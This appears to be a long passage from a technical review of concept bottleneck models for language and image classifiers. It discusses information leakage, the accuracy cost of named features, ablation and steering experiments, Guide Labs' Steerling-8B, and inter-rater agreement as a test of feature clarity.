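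| Task and backbone | Random features | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10 kinds of object), CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object), CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| 200 bird species, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| 200 bird species, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

On CIFAR10, random features came close to the best possible accuracy when the classifier could use enough of them. Limiting how many it can use lowers their accuracy to 67.6%, so the limit does separate meaningful features from meaningless ones to some extent.

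The last line is less reassuring because, with the ResNet-18 backbone, random features beat those of Label-free CBM by 15 points and trailed those of VLG-CBM by only 7. The NEC limits the average number of features per category, so each of the 200 species could have its own five of the 512 random features, and the classifier as a whole could still use most of them. Accuracy at a fixed NEC is therefore most informative when compared with the accuracy of random features on the same backbone.

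Limiting the number of features a classifier uses also makes short explanations of its decisions more accurate. Many programs show only the five largest contributions to a decision, which can leave out others that affected it. To test whether five are enough, Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species. This changed 49%, 81% and 98% of the decisions in three earlier models trained without a limit, but only 0.12% in VLG-CBM, which was trained with an NEC of 5.

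### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, thinks developers shouldn't try to eliminate leakage. He observes that real feature lists are nearly always incomplete. For example, a list that lacks "scales" can't reliably identify reptiles. A bottleneck that passes on only the features in an incomplete list has to be inaccurate, and he expects that people won't use an inaccurate model, however interpretable it is.

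He calls leakage "benign" if the additional information makes up for what the list of features lacks, and if all the classifier's information about a listed feature is in the part of the model that an intervention changes. In a fraud filter with benign leakage, spelling mistakes could influence the verdict, but setting "time pressure" to 0 would remove all the influence of time pressure without changing the influence of spelling mistakes.

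To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that measures how wrong the predicted category is when the program replaces all the feature scores with their true values and keeps the additional information. The final predictor learns to use true feature values when it gets them. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising this term secures the first condition. For the second he has only a hypothesis, that networks tend to learn simple solutions and that it is simpler to use a feature value where it already is than to encode it again elsewhere.

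His main test uses the 200 bird species with only 22 of the usual 112 features. One classifier has just these features and uses independent training, so it leaks very little. The other, a hybrid, has the same 22 features and 500 unnamed units:

| | 22 features only | Hybrid with 500 unnamed units |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Quality of the feature scores (AUC) | 0.939 | 0.937 |

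The AUC is the chance that an image with the feature gets a higher score than one without it. Correcting the features improved the hybrid's predictions too, but had almost no effect without the additional loss term.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.3 of its top five with the classifier that had no unnamed units. Two such classifiers, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. A hybrid trained without the new term shared only 2.0. He concludes that critics who call leaky models less interpretable need to name a test that the well-trained hybrid fails.

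One test is whether a user can reach the same results as the model, as Barbiero and colleagues require. Someone with the 22 scores and the weights can reproduce every decision of the smaller classifier, including its many mistakes. She can't do this for the hybrid, which also uses 500 units she can't read. Those units are presumably why the hybrid names the right species at least 25.7 percentage points more often. Comparing the weights doesn't show which inputs determine the hybrid's decisions, because hundreds of small contributions can outweigh five large ones.

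Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of features can't fully explain a model's predictions, even without leakage. This seems to confuse explaining a classifier's answer with explaining a bird's species. An incomplete list can fully explain the answer of a classifier that uses nothing else, even though it can't explain why the bird belongs to its species.

Still, his experiments refute the claim that additional information always makes corrections useless. They also suggest a reasonable compromise. If the final predictor is linear and the unnamed units are separate, a program can add up those units' contributions and show them as one item, such as "unnamed evidence: +1.3". The user can then see how much of the logit the named features leave unexplained. A program can't do this for leakage inside the "time pressure" score, because nobody can tell which part of the 0.59 is time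 pressure. The hybrid therefore supports the use of open side channels much more than it supports hidden information in named scores.

Barbiero and colleagues accept that controlled leakage of information about the category can help when the list of features is incomplete. But they consider leakage between features always undesirable, because the scores then no longer mean what they are supposed to mean.

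Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can harm corrections when new inputs differ from the training data, a problem he had studied in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025). Fraud filters constantly receive such inputs because fraudsters change their methods. He also accepts that leakage may let a model rely on misleading shortcuts, but regards this as a general problem of neural networks. It is, but people often choose a bottleneck because they hope to see those shortcuts.

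### How much of this applies to text

Margeloiu, Mahinpei, Srivastava and Espinosa Zarlenga all ran their experiments on images or synthetic numerical data. Leakage should work the same way with text, since a bottleneck layer computes its scores from a hidden state in either case. It is harder to say how large the effect is in practice.

The clearest example of leakage in text is Bidusa and Markovitch's classifier, which recognised opinions using only scores for subjects. A Text Bottleneck Model allows only a few answers per feature, which leaves little room for hidden differences in degree, though GPT-4's errors may still depend on the category. Leakage is much easier in the Speech Concept Bottleneck Model, which passes soft probabilities to a neural network, and in CB-LLMs, whose hundreds of soft scores are trained on targets that already reflect the category.

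Replacing scores with ordinary language doesn't necessarily prevent leakage. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) have a language model describe each image in several short texts, remove the category names, and train RoBERTa to classify the image from the texts alone. They call this free of leakage by construction, because the classifier never receives the image and the model that writes the descriptions never learns from the categories. But a free description has no fixed meaning against which to judge whether extra information has leaked through. Its length, word choice and hesitations can all carry information, and the classifier that reads it is an ordinary end-to-end text classifier. Cagliyan and colleagues explain its decisions post hoc, identifying important phrases by deleting them and measuring how far the logit falls.

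Leakage is also harder to measure in text classifiers. The mutual information measures compare each score with the true value of its feature. The bird and x-ray datasets supply those values, but there are usually none when a language model has invented the features and scored the texts, so someone would first have to read a sample of the texts and judge each feature by hand. A comparison with random features needs no such labels, and a developer could run it on any classifier with a bottleneck layer.

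## What the restriction costs in accuracy

A bottleneck classifier discards everything about a text that its features don't capture, so one would expect it to make more mistakes than an end-to-end model. In published comparisons on text, the loss in accuracy ranges from zero to 26 percentage points, depending on the task and on how the researchers trained the two models. Leakage can make the loss look smaller than it is, because the classifier still benefits from information that the feature names don't cover.

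### Topics and sentiment

The most favourable results come from *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. Its classifiers (CB-LLMs) and the end-to-end models in the table all use RoBERTa-base as their backbone. Training a CB-LLM adjusts the backbone and the feature layer together, then fits a linear final predictor. "Correction" sets a feature's training score to zero when the feature belongs to a different category from the text. The last column stands in for Text Bottleneck Models and C3M. Its results come from having Llama 3 8B score 1,000 texts per dataset.

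| Dataset | Features | End-to-end | CB-LLM with correction | CB-LLM without correction | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 208 | 94.6% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 92.7% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 248 | 97.8% | 98.1% | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| AG News (4 topics) | 216 | 95.1% | 94.5% | 90.1% | 89.7% |
| DBpedia (14 types of entry) | 476 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 98.4% |

With the correction, the CB-LLM's accuracy is within about half a percentage point of the end-to-end model's on every dataset. Without it, the CB-LLM is 4.5 to 5 points less accurate than the end-to-end model on three of the four. On Yelp, it misclassifies 6.9% of reviews, about three times the end-to-end model's 2.2%.

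The correction puts the category into the training scores, so label entanglement may explain some of the near-parity, but accuracy figures can't show how much.

The paper also says that CB-LLMs significantly outperform the earlier methods even without the correction. This holds on all four datasets when GPT-2 is the backbone, but with RoBERTa the CB-LLMs lead only on AG News, by 0.4 points, and trail on the other three. Neither comparison is quite fair to the earlier methods, because they had 1,000 scored texts per dataset while the CB-LLMs had up to 560,000.

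With the correction, GPT-2 loses between 0.4 and 1.9 points on three datasets and gains 0.1 on DBpedia. With Google's Gemma 2, the CB-LLM beats the end-to-end model on Yelp by 2.3 points. But that end-to-end model reached only 96.3%, less than the much smaller RoBERTa and GPT-2, so its training probably went badly.

Ranjbar and colleagues also used RoBERTa-base on AG News, with 56 features at each of its 12 layers, or 672 in total. Training the backbone and the adapters together gave 94.4% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for their end-to-end model. Training the backbone on the task first, then freezing it and training the adapters, gave 95.1%. That is 0.3 points above their end-to-end model, but differences this small may only reflect how well each team trained its models, since end-to-end RoBERTa also reached 95.1% in the CB-LLM experiments.

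### Emotions

The loss is larger when the categories are emotions. The GoEmotions dataset has 28 labels, including "pride", "relief" and "neutral", and a comment can have more than one. Since most labels are absent from most comments, researchers measure performance by F1 instead of accuracy:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the classifier's "pride" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of proud comments that it finds. The test set has 16 proud comments, so a classifier that labels 20 comments as proud and is right about 10 has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.625 and an F1 of 0.56. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all labels, so "pride" counts as much as the most common label.

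Ranjbar and colleagues compared several versions of their classifier, all built on RoBERTa-base. The regularisers are the penalties that favour few, distinct features.

| Version | Regularisers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end model | none | 0.523 |
| Adapters on 12 layers (672 features), trained with the backbone | yes | 0.459 |
| Adapters on 12 layers, trained with the backbone | no | 0.451 |
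| Adapter on the last layer only, trained with the backbone | yes | 0.459 |
| Adapter on the last layer only, trained with the backbone | no | 0.463 |
| Adapters on 12 layers, backbone first trained on the task, then frozen | yes | 0.509 |
| Adapters on 12 layers, frozen backbone never trained on the task | yes | 0.380 |

Accuracy in the second to fifth rows varies no more than it does between repeated runs, so the regularisers barely reduce it. Accuracy falls whenever the backbone learns the task through the adapters, whether or not training encourages the features to be interpretable.

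Most of the accuracy loss seems to come from training the backbone through the bottleneck, rather than from the adapters being too narrow to carry the necessary information. The model in the sixth row has the same kind of bottleneck but a frozen backbone, and it loses only 0.014, compared with 0.064 for joint training. This may be because, in joint training, the backbone can only learn from errors that reach it through the adapters, which are untrained at the start. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the frozen backbone had a separate round of training. Still, it suggests that a developer should train an ordinary classifier first and attach the bottleneck afterwards.

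More than half of the loss under joint training comes from the eight rarest labels, each with fewer than 100 test comments. Their F1 fell by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.029 for the two most common labels. F1 for "pride" fell from 0.496 to 0.333. When the backbone was trained first and then frozen, the rare labels still lost 0.049, but the other twenty lost almost nothing. Results for the very rarest labels are unreliable; "grief", for example, has only six test comments.

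### Toxicity and hate speech

For toxic comments, Ranjbar and colleagues used a newer backbone, ModernBERT-base, with 40 features at every layer and joint training. The F1 for toxicity in general was 0.708, compared with 0.716 for the end-to-end model. Macro-F1 over six labels, including "insult" and "threat", was 0.579, compared with 0.594. These losses are much smaller than those for emotions, perhaps because the training set had 1.4 million comments, about 33 times as many as in GoEmotions.

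The Speech Concept Bottleneck Model uses a frozen Llama 3.1 8B to score texts on adjectives and trains only a small network on the scores. It has at most about 275 adjectives, because its relevance gate needs a weight for every pair of them and the whole network has only about 76,000 weights. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues compared its macro-F1 with that of several end-to-end models, of which XLM-RoBERTa-large did best on average:

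| Dataset | Categories | Speech Concept Bottleneck Model | XLM-RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermEval (German) | offensive, other | 0.781 | 0.786 |
| ELF22 | overt trolling, covert trolling | 0.693 | 0.680 |
| HS-CS | hate, counter speech, neutral | 0.581 | 0.572 |
| TSNH | counter speech, other | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| CONAN | seven types of counter speech | 0.630 | 0.746 |
| Average | | 0.685 | 0.713 |

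The bottleneck classifier is slightly ahead on two datasets and far behind on CONAN. Both it and XLM-RoBERTa-large beat the best previously published results on the same four of the five datasets. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues stress the bottleneck classifier's improvement over those results, but it is no evidence that the bottleneck improves accuracy.

CONAN's categories include replies that cite facts, ask a question or are unrelated to the original comment. Adjectives such as "hostile" and "conciliatory" describe tone, which reveals little about whether a reply contains a fact. When the final predictor also received an end-to-end model's representation of the text, macro-F1 on CONAN rose to 0.714. The missing information was therefore in the text but not in the adjective scores. (This version has a side channel, so its adjectives no longer account for the whole decision.)

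The same experiments also tested asking the language model for the category directly. Llama 3.1 averaged only 0.424 this way, compared with 0.685 when a trained network used Llama's answers about adjectives. Much of this difference presumably comes from the network's training on thousands of labelled texts. GPT-4o, given five labelled examples with each question, averaged 0.660. Both are 2024 models, and current ones may do considerably better.

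A simpler final predictor would have performed almost as well. Logistic regression on the same adjective scores averaged 0.670, 0.015 less than the gated network, and anyone can retrace the regression's decisions as a weighted sum.

### The cost of naming the features

A bottleneck limits a classifier to a small number of scores and requires each score to correspond to something a person can name. Wang and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much each restriction reduces accuracy.

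Wang and colleagues used ten two-category tasks with 1,000 texts each. For comparison, a frozen OpenAI model turned each text into 3,072 unnamed numbers, and a classifier used either all of these numbers or a smaller set produced by principal component analysis. The smaller set had as many numbers as LLM-assisted Feature Discovery had features for that task. These comparison models aren't end-to-end, because the OpenAI model wasn't trained on the tasks. Wang and colleagues mention fine-tuned BERT as an upper bound but give no results for it.

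| Task | Features | Named features | Same number of unnamed scores | All 3,072 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 3 | 77.5% | 67.0% | 79.0% |
| Advertising texts | 22 | 66.5% | 53.5% | 63.0% |
| Science and technology news | 26 | 85.5% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| Sports news | 33 | 88.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Sarcasm | 15 | 57.5% | 63.5% | 68.0% |
| Deceptive reviews | 22 | 60.0% | 85.5% | 86.0% |
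| Average of all ten tasks | | 70.8% | 76.3% | 78.2% |

On average, compressing the row lowers accuracy by about 2 points, and replacing the unnamed scores with named features lowers it by another 5.5. Part of the second loss may come from rounding, since the named features are yes/no and the unnamed scores are not. Text Bottleneck Models, with two to nine features, averaged 70.7% accuracy.

The results for single tasks are uncertain. They are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test set of about 200 texts, so chance alone could produce differences of several points. The 26-point loss on deceptive reviews is too large to be explained by chance.

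### Why some tasks lose more than others

The loss in accuracy seems to depend more on whether the categories differ in ways that are easy to name, and whether a text gives more than one clue, than on the number of categories. The corrected CB-LLM lost no accuracy on DBpedia, which has 14 categories, while the named features did only slightly better than guessing on deceptive reviews, which have two.

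A bottleneck classifier can nearly match an unrestricted one at identifying news topics or favourable reviews, but this is a poor guide to its accuracy on fine-grained labels. A football report usually mentions teams, players, a score and a league, so if the feature list lacks one of these, the others still identify the topic. A short comment such as "I finally did it" could express pride, relief or joy, and a feature for positive emotion would not tell them apart. Each such distinction needs its own feature, and a rare emotion has few training texts from which to learn it.

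Deceptive reviews are also hard to detect because their writers try to sound like real customers, so the differences from genuine reviews may lie in habits of wording that nobody would think to list as signs of deception. Wang and colleagues found that a classifier using only 22 individual words, selected by a statistical test, reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for the 22 features a language model proposed. A person can easily read the 22 words but may not understand why they indicate deception.

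The same contrast appears within a single task. Ranjbar and colleagues had the language model Qwen2 7B fill in a missing verb, choosing from its whole vocabulary. A bottleneck of 768 features lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 50.8%. Accuracy did not fall for auxiliary verbs such as "is" and "have", which often follow from the grammar of the sentence. For other verbs, it fell from 43.4% to 38.8%, because choosing the exact word takes more detail than the features preserved.

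### Accuracy with fewer features

Five yes/no features allow 32 combinations, which is barely enough to give each of 28 emotions its own, and only if every feature splits the emotions in exactly the right way. In practice, a fine-grained task needs many more features. Accuracy doesn't fall at a fixed rate as the number of features decreases, because it depends heavily on what the features are.

In the sports task of Wang and colleagues, a Text Bottleneck Model with two features reached 98.0% accuracy, nearly ten points more than the 33 features in the table. One of the two, "mention of athlete or sports team", reached 97.2% by itself. This feature almost restates the category, so most of the list's accuracy comes from label entanglement. On sarcasm, "mock sincerity" alone reached 71.3%, slightly more than the full list of six features.

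Developers can also keep a long list of features but make the classifier rely on fewer of them. When Ranjbar and colleagues varied the strength of their regularisers on GoEmotions, the share of total activation in the ten strongest features rose from 7% to 17%, while macro-F1 stayed between 0.447 and 0.454. In the toxicity classifier, the ten strongest features carried 96% of the activation, and the classifier performed only slightly worse than the end-to-end model.

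The penalty that sets many of a CB-LLM's final weights to zero also lowers accuracy only slightly. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* reports that, with GPT-2 as the backbone, the penalty lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 points when the training scores had been corrected and by 0.2 to 0.8 points when they had not. One would expect this if each corrected feature carries a lot of information about the category, since losing some features would then matter less.

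The Bayesian search of Feng and colleagues also gets competitive results from short lists of features, but their comparison with a neural network used images. They divided 200 bird species into 37 families and trained a separate classifier for each family, using four to ten features. Average accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 66.4% for ResNet50, a standard image network. The margins of error overlap widely, and ResNet50 was at a disadvantage because Feng and colleagues trained only its last layer and had few images per family.

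Feng and colleagues' hospital experiment did use text. An existing model used laboratory results and other tabular data to predict whether heart failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient who returns above one who doesn't, was 0.60. Adding four yes/no features from the clinical notes raised this to 0.64. They trained no end-to-end model on the notes, so we don't know how much useful information the four features missed.

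## How the bottleneck changes the model's reasoning

Accuracy shows how much useful information gets through the features, but not which features a decision depends on or whether the network that computes them works differently from an ordinary one. To find out which features matter, researchers change the features' scores in a trained classifier and observe its output.

### Removing the features that support a decision

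Ranjbar and colleagues tested their Gated Concept Adapters this way. They rank the features for each text and label by a support score, which is simply each feature's contribution to the label's logit (layer weight × feature score × final weight). A negative feature score can also support a label, provided the final weight is negative too. In targeted ablation, they set the features with the highest support to zero and recompute the label's probability. In random ablation, they do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen features. They then compute

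gap = average drop after targeted ablation − average drop after random ablation

One comment in the emotion dataset reads "Lol! But I love your last name though. XD". The classifier gave it a probability of 0.869 for amusement and 0.867 for love. Removing the features that most supported amusement lowered the probability of amusement to 0.113, and removing those that most supported love lowered the probability of love to 0.129.

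The table gives the averages for classifiers whose backbone and adapters were trained together. In the verb task, the model doesn't combine the features in a simple weighted sum, so Ranjbar and colleagues estimated support from how much the correct word's logit changes when each score changes.

| Task | Drop after targeted ablation | Drop after random ablation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions (GoEmotions) | 0.283 | 0.001 | 0.282 |
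| Toxic comments | 0.347 | 0.003 | 0.344 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.396 | 0.001 | 0.395 |
| Missing verb (Qwen2 7B) | 0.316 | 0.004 | 0.312 |

The emotion figures are for removing ten features per label. Removing five gave a gap of 0.200, and removing twenty gave 0.352. In the verb task, targeted ablation changed the model's chosen word in 36% of cases, compared with 3% for random ablation.

A large gap shows that the final predictor relies on the highest-ranked features. This is expected, because the ranking picks out the features that add most to the logit, and removing them would have to lower the logit if the layer weights stayed fixed. The size of the gap therefore mostly reflects how much of the support comes from a few features.

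The comparison with removing random features is also a weak test. On average, only about 22 of the toxicity classifier's 880 features are noticeably active, so ten features picked at random would include none of the active ones more than three-quarters of the time. A stricter test would remove ten equally active features that support some other label.

The gap doesn't measure whether the features have clear meanings either. Ranjbar and colleagues trained some classifiers without the regularisers, the penalties that favour few and distinct features, and also tested two methods developed by others:

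| Classifier | Gap on GoEmotions | Gap on AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters on 12 layers, with regularisers | 0.282 | 0.395 |
| Adapters on 12 layers, without regularisers | 0.368 | 0.049 |
| Adapters on 12 layers, with regularisers, backbone trained first and then frozen | 0.464 | 0.426 |
| Adapter on the last layer only, with regularisers | 0.395 | not tested |
| Adapter on the last layer only, without regularisers | 0.479 | not tested |
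| CB-LLM | not tested | 0.309 |
| HI-Concept, which looks for features with a large effect on the output | not tested | 0.830 |

Leaving out the regularisers made the gap much smaller on news topics but larger on emotions. The last-layer classifiers have only 56 features, so removing ten of them takes away much of the evidence. HI-Concept has the largest gap because its ten strongest features carry 99.8% of the activation, but its features also overlap more than those of any other classifier in the AG News comparison.

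This kind of ablation also cannot show that the backbone reasons with the features, because it changes the scores only after the backbone has run.

### Which layers the decisions draw on

In the verb task, the adapters read from the last 12 layers of the language model. The final layer accounted for 33% of the features' activation and the last three layers together for 68%. The emotion classifiers relied mainly on late layers only when the backbone was already trained and frozen.

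These figures show which layers the predictor gets its evidence from, but the model may have computed that evidence in earlier layers. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so a sign of anger detected at layer 3 may still be available at layer 12. An adapter on the last layer alone performed as well on emotions as adapters on all twelve, so the earlier layers apparently contained no useful information that was missing from the last.

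### Adjusting a finished classifier

Features can help correct a classifier even if nobody knows what they mean. Ranjbar and colleagues froze a trained toxicity classifier and learned a multiplier for each pair of feature and label, plus a small adjustment to each bias. They aimed to make the classifier less sensitive to mentions of identity groups while otherwise preserving its decisions.

With the multipliers, replacing one identity term in a comment with another changed the toxicity logit by 0.24 on average, down from 0.45 without them. The classifier also ranked toxic comments that didn't mention an identity above harmless comments that did 93.4% of the time, up from 90.5%.

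But it got worse at ranking toxic comments that mention an identity group above harmless ones that don't, from 97.0% to 95.1%. Its F1 for toxicity also fell, from 0.708 to 0.698. The multipliers made identity mentions count for less, even in comments that attack a group.

### Removing "overpriced" from a review classifier

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which the developers removed one named feature, "overpriced", from their CB-LLM classifier of Yelp reviews. People in different places disagree about what is overpriced, so someone might want the classifier to ignore complaints about price. Removing the feature only required deleting its weights in the final predictor.

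As a result, the predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. In one, a customer enjoyed the lobster tails but complained about the price. Without "overpriced", the features "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" determined the prediction.

The developers then used a separate language model, BART, to check whether the 2,726 reviews implied that something was overpriced. BART classified 2,162 of them (79%) as implying this. The developers conclude that most of these reviews had been classified as negative because of "overpriced".

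Judging the 79% also requires knowing how often BART finds "overpriced" in negative reviews whose classification didn't change, which the paper doesn't report. If the rate were 20%, the feature would clearly respond to complaints about price, but if it were 75%, the 79% would be very weak evidence of that, because BART would find the complaint in most negative reviews anyway. It would also help to know how many reviews change classification when someone removes a different negative feature with similar weights.

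The 564 reviews in which BART found no such complaint need explaining too. BART may have missed some complaints. The feature may also have learned to respond partly to general dissatisfaction, because the correction step in training set "overpriced" to zero in every positive review. If so, removing the feature also removes evidence that has nothing to do with price.

The new classifications are also not necessarily better. The original classifier was nearly always right, so most of the 2,726 customers had probably given a low rating. Ignoring the price made the classifier less accurate at predicting those ratings, though that may be acceptable to someone who only wants to know about the food.

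### Unnamed units beside the features

In the CB-LLM that generates text, a final linear layer predicts the next token from the named features and from a side channel of unnamed units. If a news generator has a feature for "sport" but its unnamed units also encode that the article is about sport, the final layer can rely on those units instead, and setting the feature to zero may not change the topic.

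The developers use adversarial training to prevent this. They add a small linear classifier that receives only the unnamed units and tries to tell which feature applies to the text. Two parts of the model then learn opposite things at the same time:

- The small classifier learns to identify the right feature.
- The unnamed units learn to make the classifier give every feature the same probability.

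For the unnamed units, training minimises

sum of p × log p

where p stands for the probability of each feature in turn. With four topics, the sum is 0 if the classifier is certain of one topic and −1.39 if it gives each of them 25%. Once the unnamed units contain nothing that helps the classifier, it can only guess. The developers discard it after training.

They tested the method on Meta's Llama 3 8B, using each dataset's categories as the features. To steer the model towards a category, they set that category's feature to 100 and all others to 0, then let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate classifier judged whether the text belonged to the intended category. If the features had no effect, the text would still match the intended category by chance one time in two, four or fourteen, depending on the number of categories.

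| Dataset | Success by chance | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 50% | 69% | 95% |
| AG News (4 topics) | 25% | 52% | 85% |
| DBpedia (14 types of entry) | 7% | 21% | 76% |

Even without adversarial training, the features doubled or tripled the success rate on AG News and DBpedia. The paper describes the results without this training as close to random, which is fair for film reviews but not for those two datasets.

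The features' accuracy at identifying a text's category differed by less than half a percentage point between the two versions. On DBpedia, accuracy was 99% in both, although steering succeeded in 21% of cases in one and 76% in the other. A feature's score can therefore accurately describe the text and still have little influence on what the model does.

Adversarial training made the film reviews less fluent. Their perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, rose from 59 to 116. On the other datasets, it rose by less than 3.

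A linear classifier detects only information that a weighted sum can extract, so the unnamed units may still contain information about the category in a more complicated form. This limitation matters less because the layer that computes the next token's logits is also linear.

### Guide Labs' model

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduces a text generator with 8 billion parameters and far more features. It has about 33,000 named features, which the developers chose and labelled in the training texts, and about 100,000 unnamed ones, which the model developed during training. Before it predicts a token, the model splits its hidden state into three parts:

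hidden state = named part + unnamed part + residual

The residual is whatever the features fail to capture, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, and the split removes no information in the finished model. Only the training encourages the model to use its features. For example, it randomly drops the residual, often replaces the named part with one built from the correct labels, and penalises correlations between the named and unnamed parts.

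*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) gives an earlier, stricter description of the design, in which the hidden state is rebuilt from the named and unnamed features alone, without the residual. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that the developers kept the residual because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

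Guide Labs attributes over 84% of the model's output to its features, and the later technical report gives 87.6%. Both figures include the unnamed features, so the share of the named ones must be smaller. The report defines the share for each predicted token as

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

where each term is the size of that part's contribution to the token's logit, ignoring its sign. Contributions that cancel each other out therefore still count. If the named features add 3 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtract 3 and the residual adds 1, the formula attributes 86% to the features, although the final logit of 1 is exactly what the residual contributed.

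Removing the residual from the finished model provides more convincing evidence. Guide Labs reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which suggests that the features contain most of the information the model needs for those tasks. However, the result doesn't show how much of that information is in the named features.

Steering was less successful. The technical report describes a test of 72 random features on a version from late in the main training run. The developers added a feature's direction to the hidden states at several layers, and another language model rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2:

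| Method | Presence of the feature | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the feature in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Steering made the feature slightly more prominent than a prompt did, but produced much worse text. About a third of the features didn't become active no matter how strongly the developers pushed them. The developers think this is because training had never included such changes, and they added steering to a further round of training.

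Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested the released model on medical messages, some of which described urgent hazards. Among the 200 cases written by a physician, it recognised 47 hazards and missed 85. The researchers then changed the 20 features most closely associated with each type of hazard. Their best result came from setting these features to zero, which corrected 17 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 it had recognised. Setting random features to zero corrected 26 missed hazards and made the model miss 29 it had recognised. The difference between hazard-related and random features was not statistically significant (p = 0.84).

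Oddly, switching off hazard-related features helped the model recognise hazards. Nearly all the feature scores were already below 0.01, so setting them to zero changed very little. The model also seems to have picked its words at random in this experiment, and if so, a tiny change to the probabilities could produce a different answer.

The test put the model at a disadvantage in other ways. The features come from a general library, although Basu and colleagues call them medical. Across all 400 cases, the model flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless messages, so it could barely tell them apart to begin with. The results cast doubt on the claim that users can easily correct this model through its features, but they are little evidence of whether users could correct a classifier that is good at its task.

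### Frozen and retrained backbones

A frozen backbone computes the same hidden states with a bottleneck as without one. AnyBottle, the Speech Concept Bottleneck Model and one version of Ranjbar and colleagues' classifier all use frozen backbones. The frozen version of that classifier had a larger ablation gap than the jointly trained version on both emotions and news topics, so a large gap doesn't require any change to the backbone.

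A bottleneck on a frozen backbone may also pick up information that the original model hardly used. Basu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of another language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The classifier ranked hazardous messages above harmless ones 98% of the time. In its own answers, Qwen identified only 45% of the hazards, or 73% when Basu and colleagues interpreted its wording more generously.

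They also tried to correct Qwen's answers with a sparse autoencoder. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and adjusted the top 20 in a middle layer, but this neither corrected any missed hazard nor made the model miss one it had recognised. They suspect that later layers compensated for the change. They had trained the autoencoder on only 400 cases, so its features may also have been poor. A bottleneck with a linear final predictor has no later layers that could undo such a change.

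CB-LLMs retrain the backbone with the features, as do Ranjbar and colleagues' main classifiers. Ordinary training on a task also changes the backbone, so the useful comparison is between the same backbone trained with and without a bottleneck. Ranjbar and colleagues compare the features that adapters find in each version's hidden states, but don't compare the hidden states directly.

On emotions, the features were more clearly organised when the backbone had first learned the task without a bottleneck. The ten strongest features carried 30% of the activation, compared with 13% after joint training, and the average correlation between features was 0.13 instead of 0.18. If learning through named or nameable features gave the backbone a clearer internal organisation, one would expect the opposite result.

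Bidusa and Markovitch come closer to comparing the representations themselves. They took a classifier trained on the original model's output and applied it, without retraining, to the modified model, to check how well the retrained later layers reproduce the original's hidden states. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on news topics and encyclopaedia entries. On Yelp reviews, it fell from 90.8% to between 87.7% and 89.8%, depending on the version. The loss was largest on the Yelp reviews, where the category is the reviewer's opinion and so has least to do with the features, which name subjects. On the other texts, the modified model's final representations stayed close to the original's, as the training was meant to ensure.

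Guide Labs trained the whole network with its features from the start. Ismail and colleagues compared models of three sizes and found that they learned at nearly the same rate with and without the feature module. The named features were also easier to detect in the part of the hidden state built from features than in the rest, so the training puts information about them in the intended part, at least to some extent.

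This separation can weaken as training continues. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the overlap between the named and unnamed parts stayed low for most of the main training run and then rose sharply in the final third. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* attributes the rise to two changes in the training schedule. The model had to predict texts with more and more words hidden, and it received the correct feature labels less often.

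## Whether the features mean what their names say

A feature can control a decision and still have the wrong name. Setting "overpriced" to zero shows whether a classifier uses that score, but someone has to read the reviews to find out whether the score is related to price. Some researchers give raters a feature's definition and ask them to apply it to texts. Others show raters the texts with the highest scores and ask whether the name fits. The second test is quicker but much easier to pass.

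### Agreement beyond chance

Wang and colleagues take their standard from social science, where researchers write down rules for classifying documents and have several people apply them independently. If people who have only the written definition reach the same answers, the feature has what Wang and colleagues call conceptual clarity. They measure it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

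Suppose two people check 100 emails for "asks for a password". Both say yes to 10 emails, both say no to 80, and they disagree about the other 10, with each saying yes to five. They agree on 90% of the emails. Each says yes to 15 emails in total, and two people who said yes to 15% of emails at random would agree on 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61. Wang and colleagues require at least 0.70, so this feature would fail.

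A clear feature can still be useless as an explanation if it just restates the category. The second test, for label entanglement, therefore limits how strongly a feature's scores may correlate with the category, whether positively or negatively.

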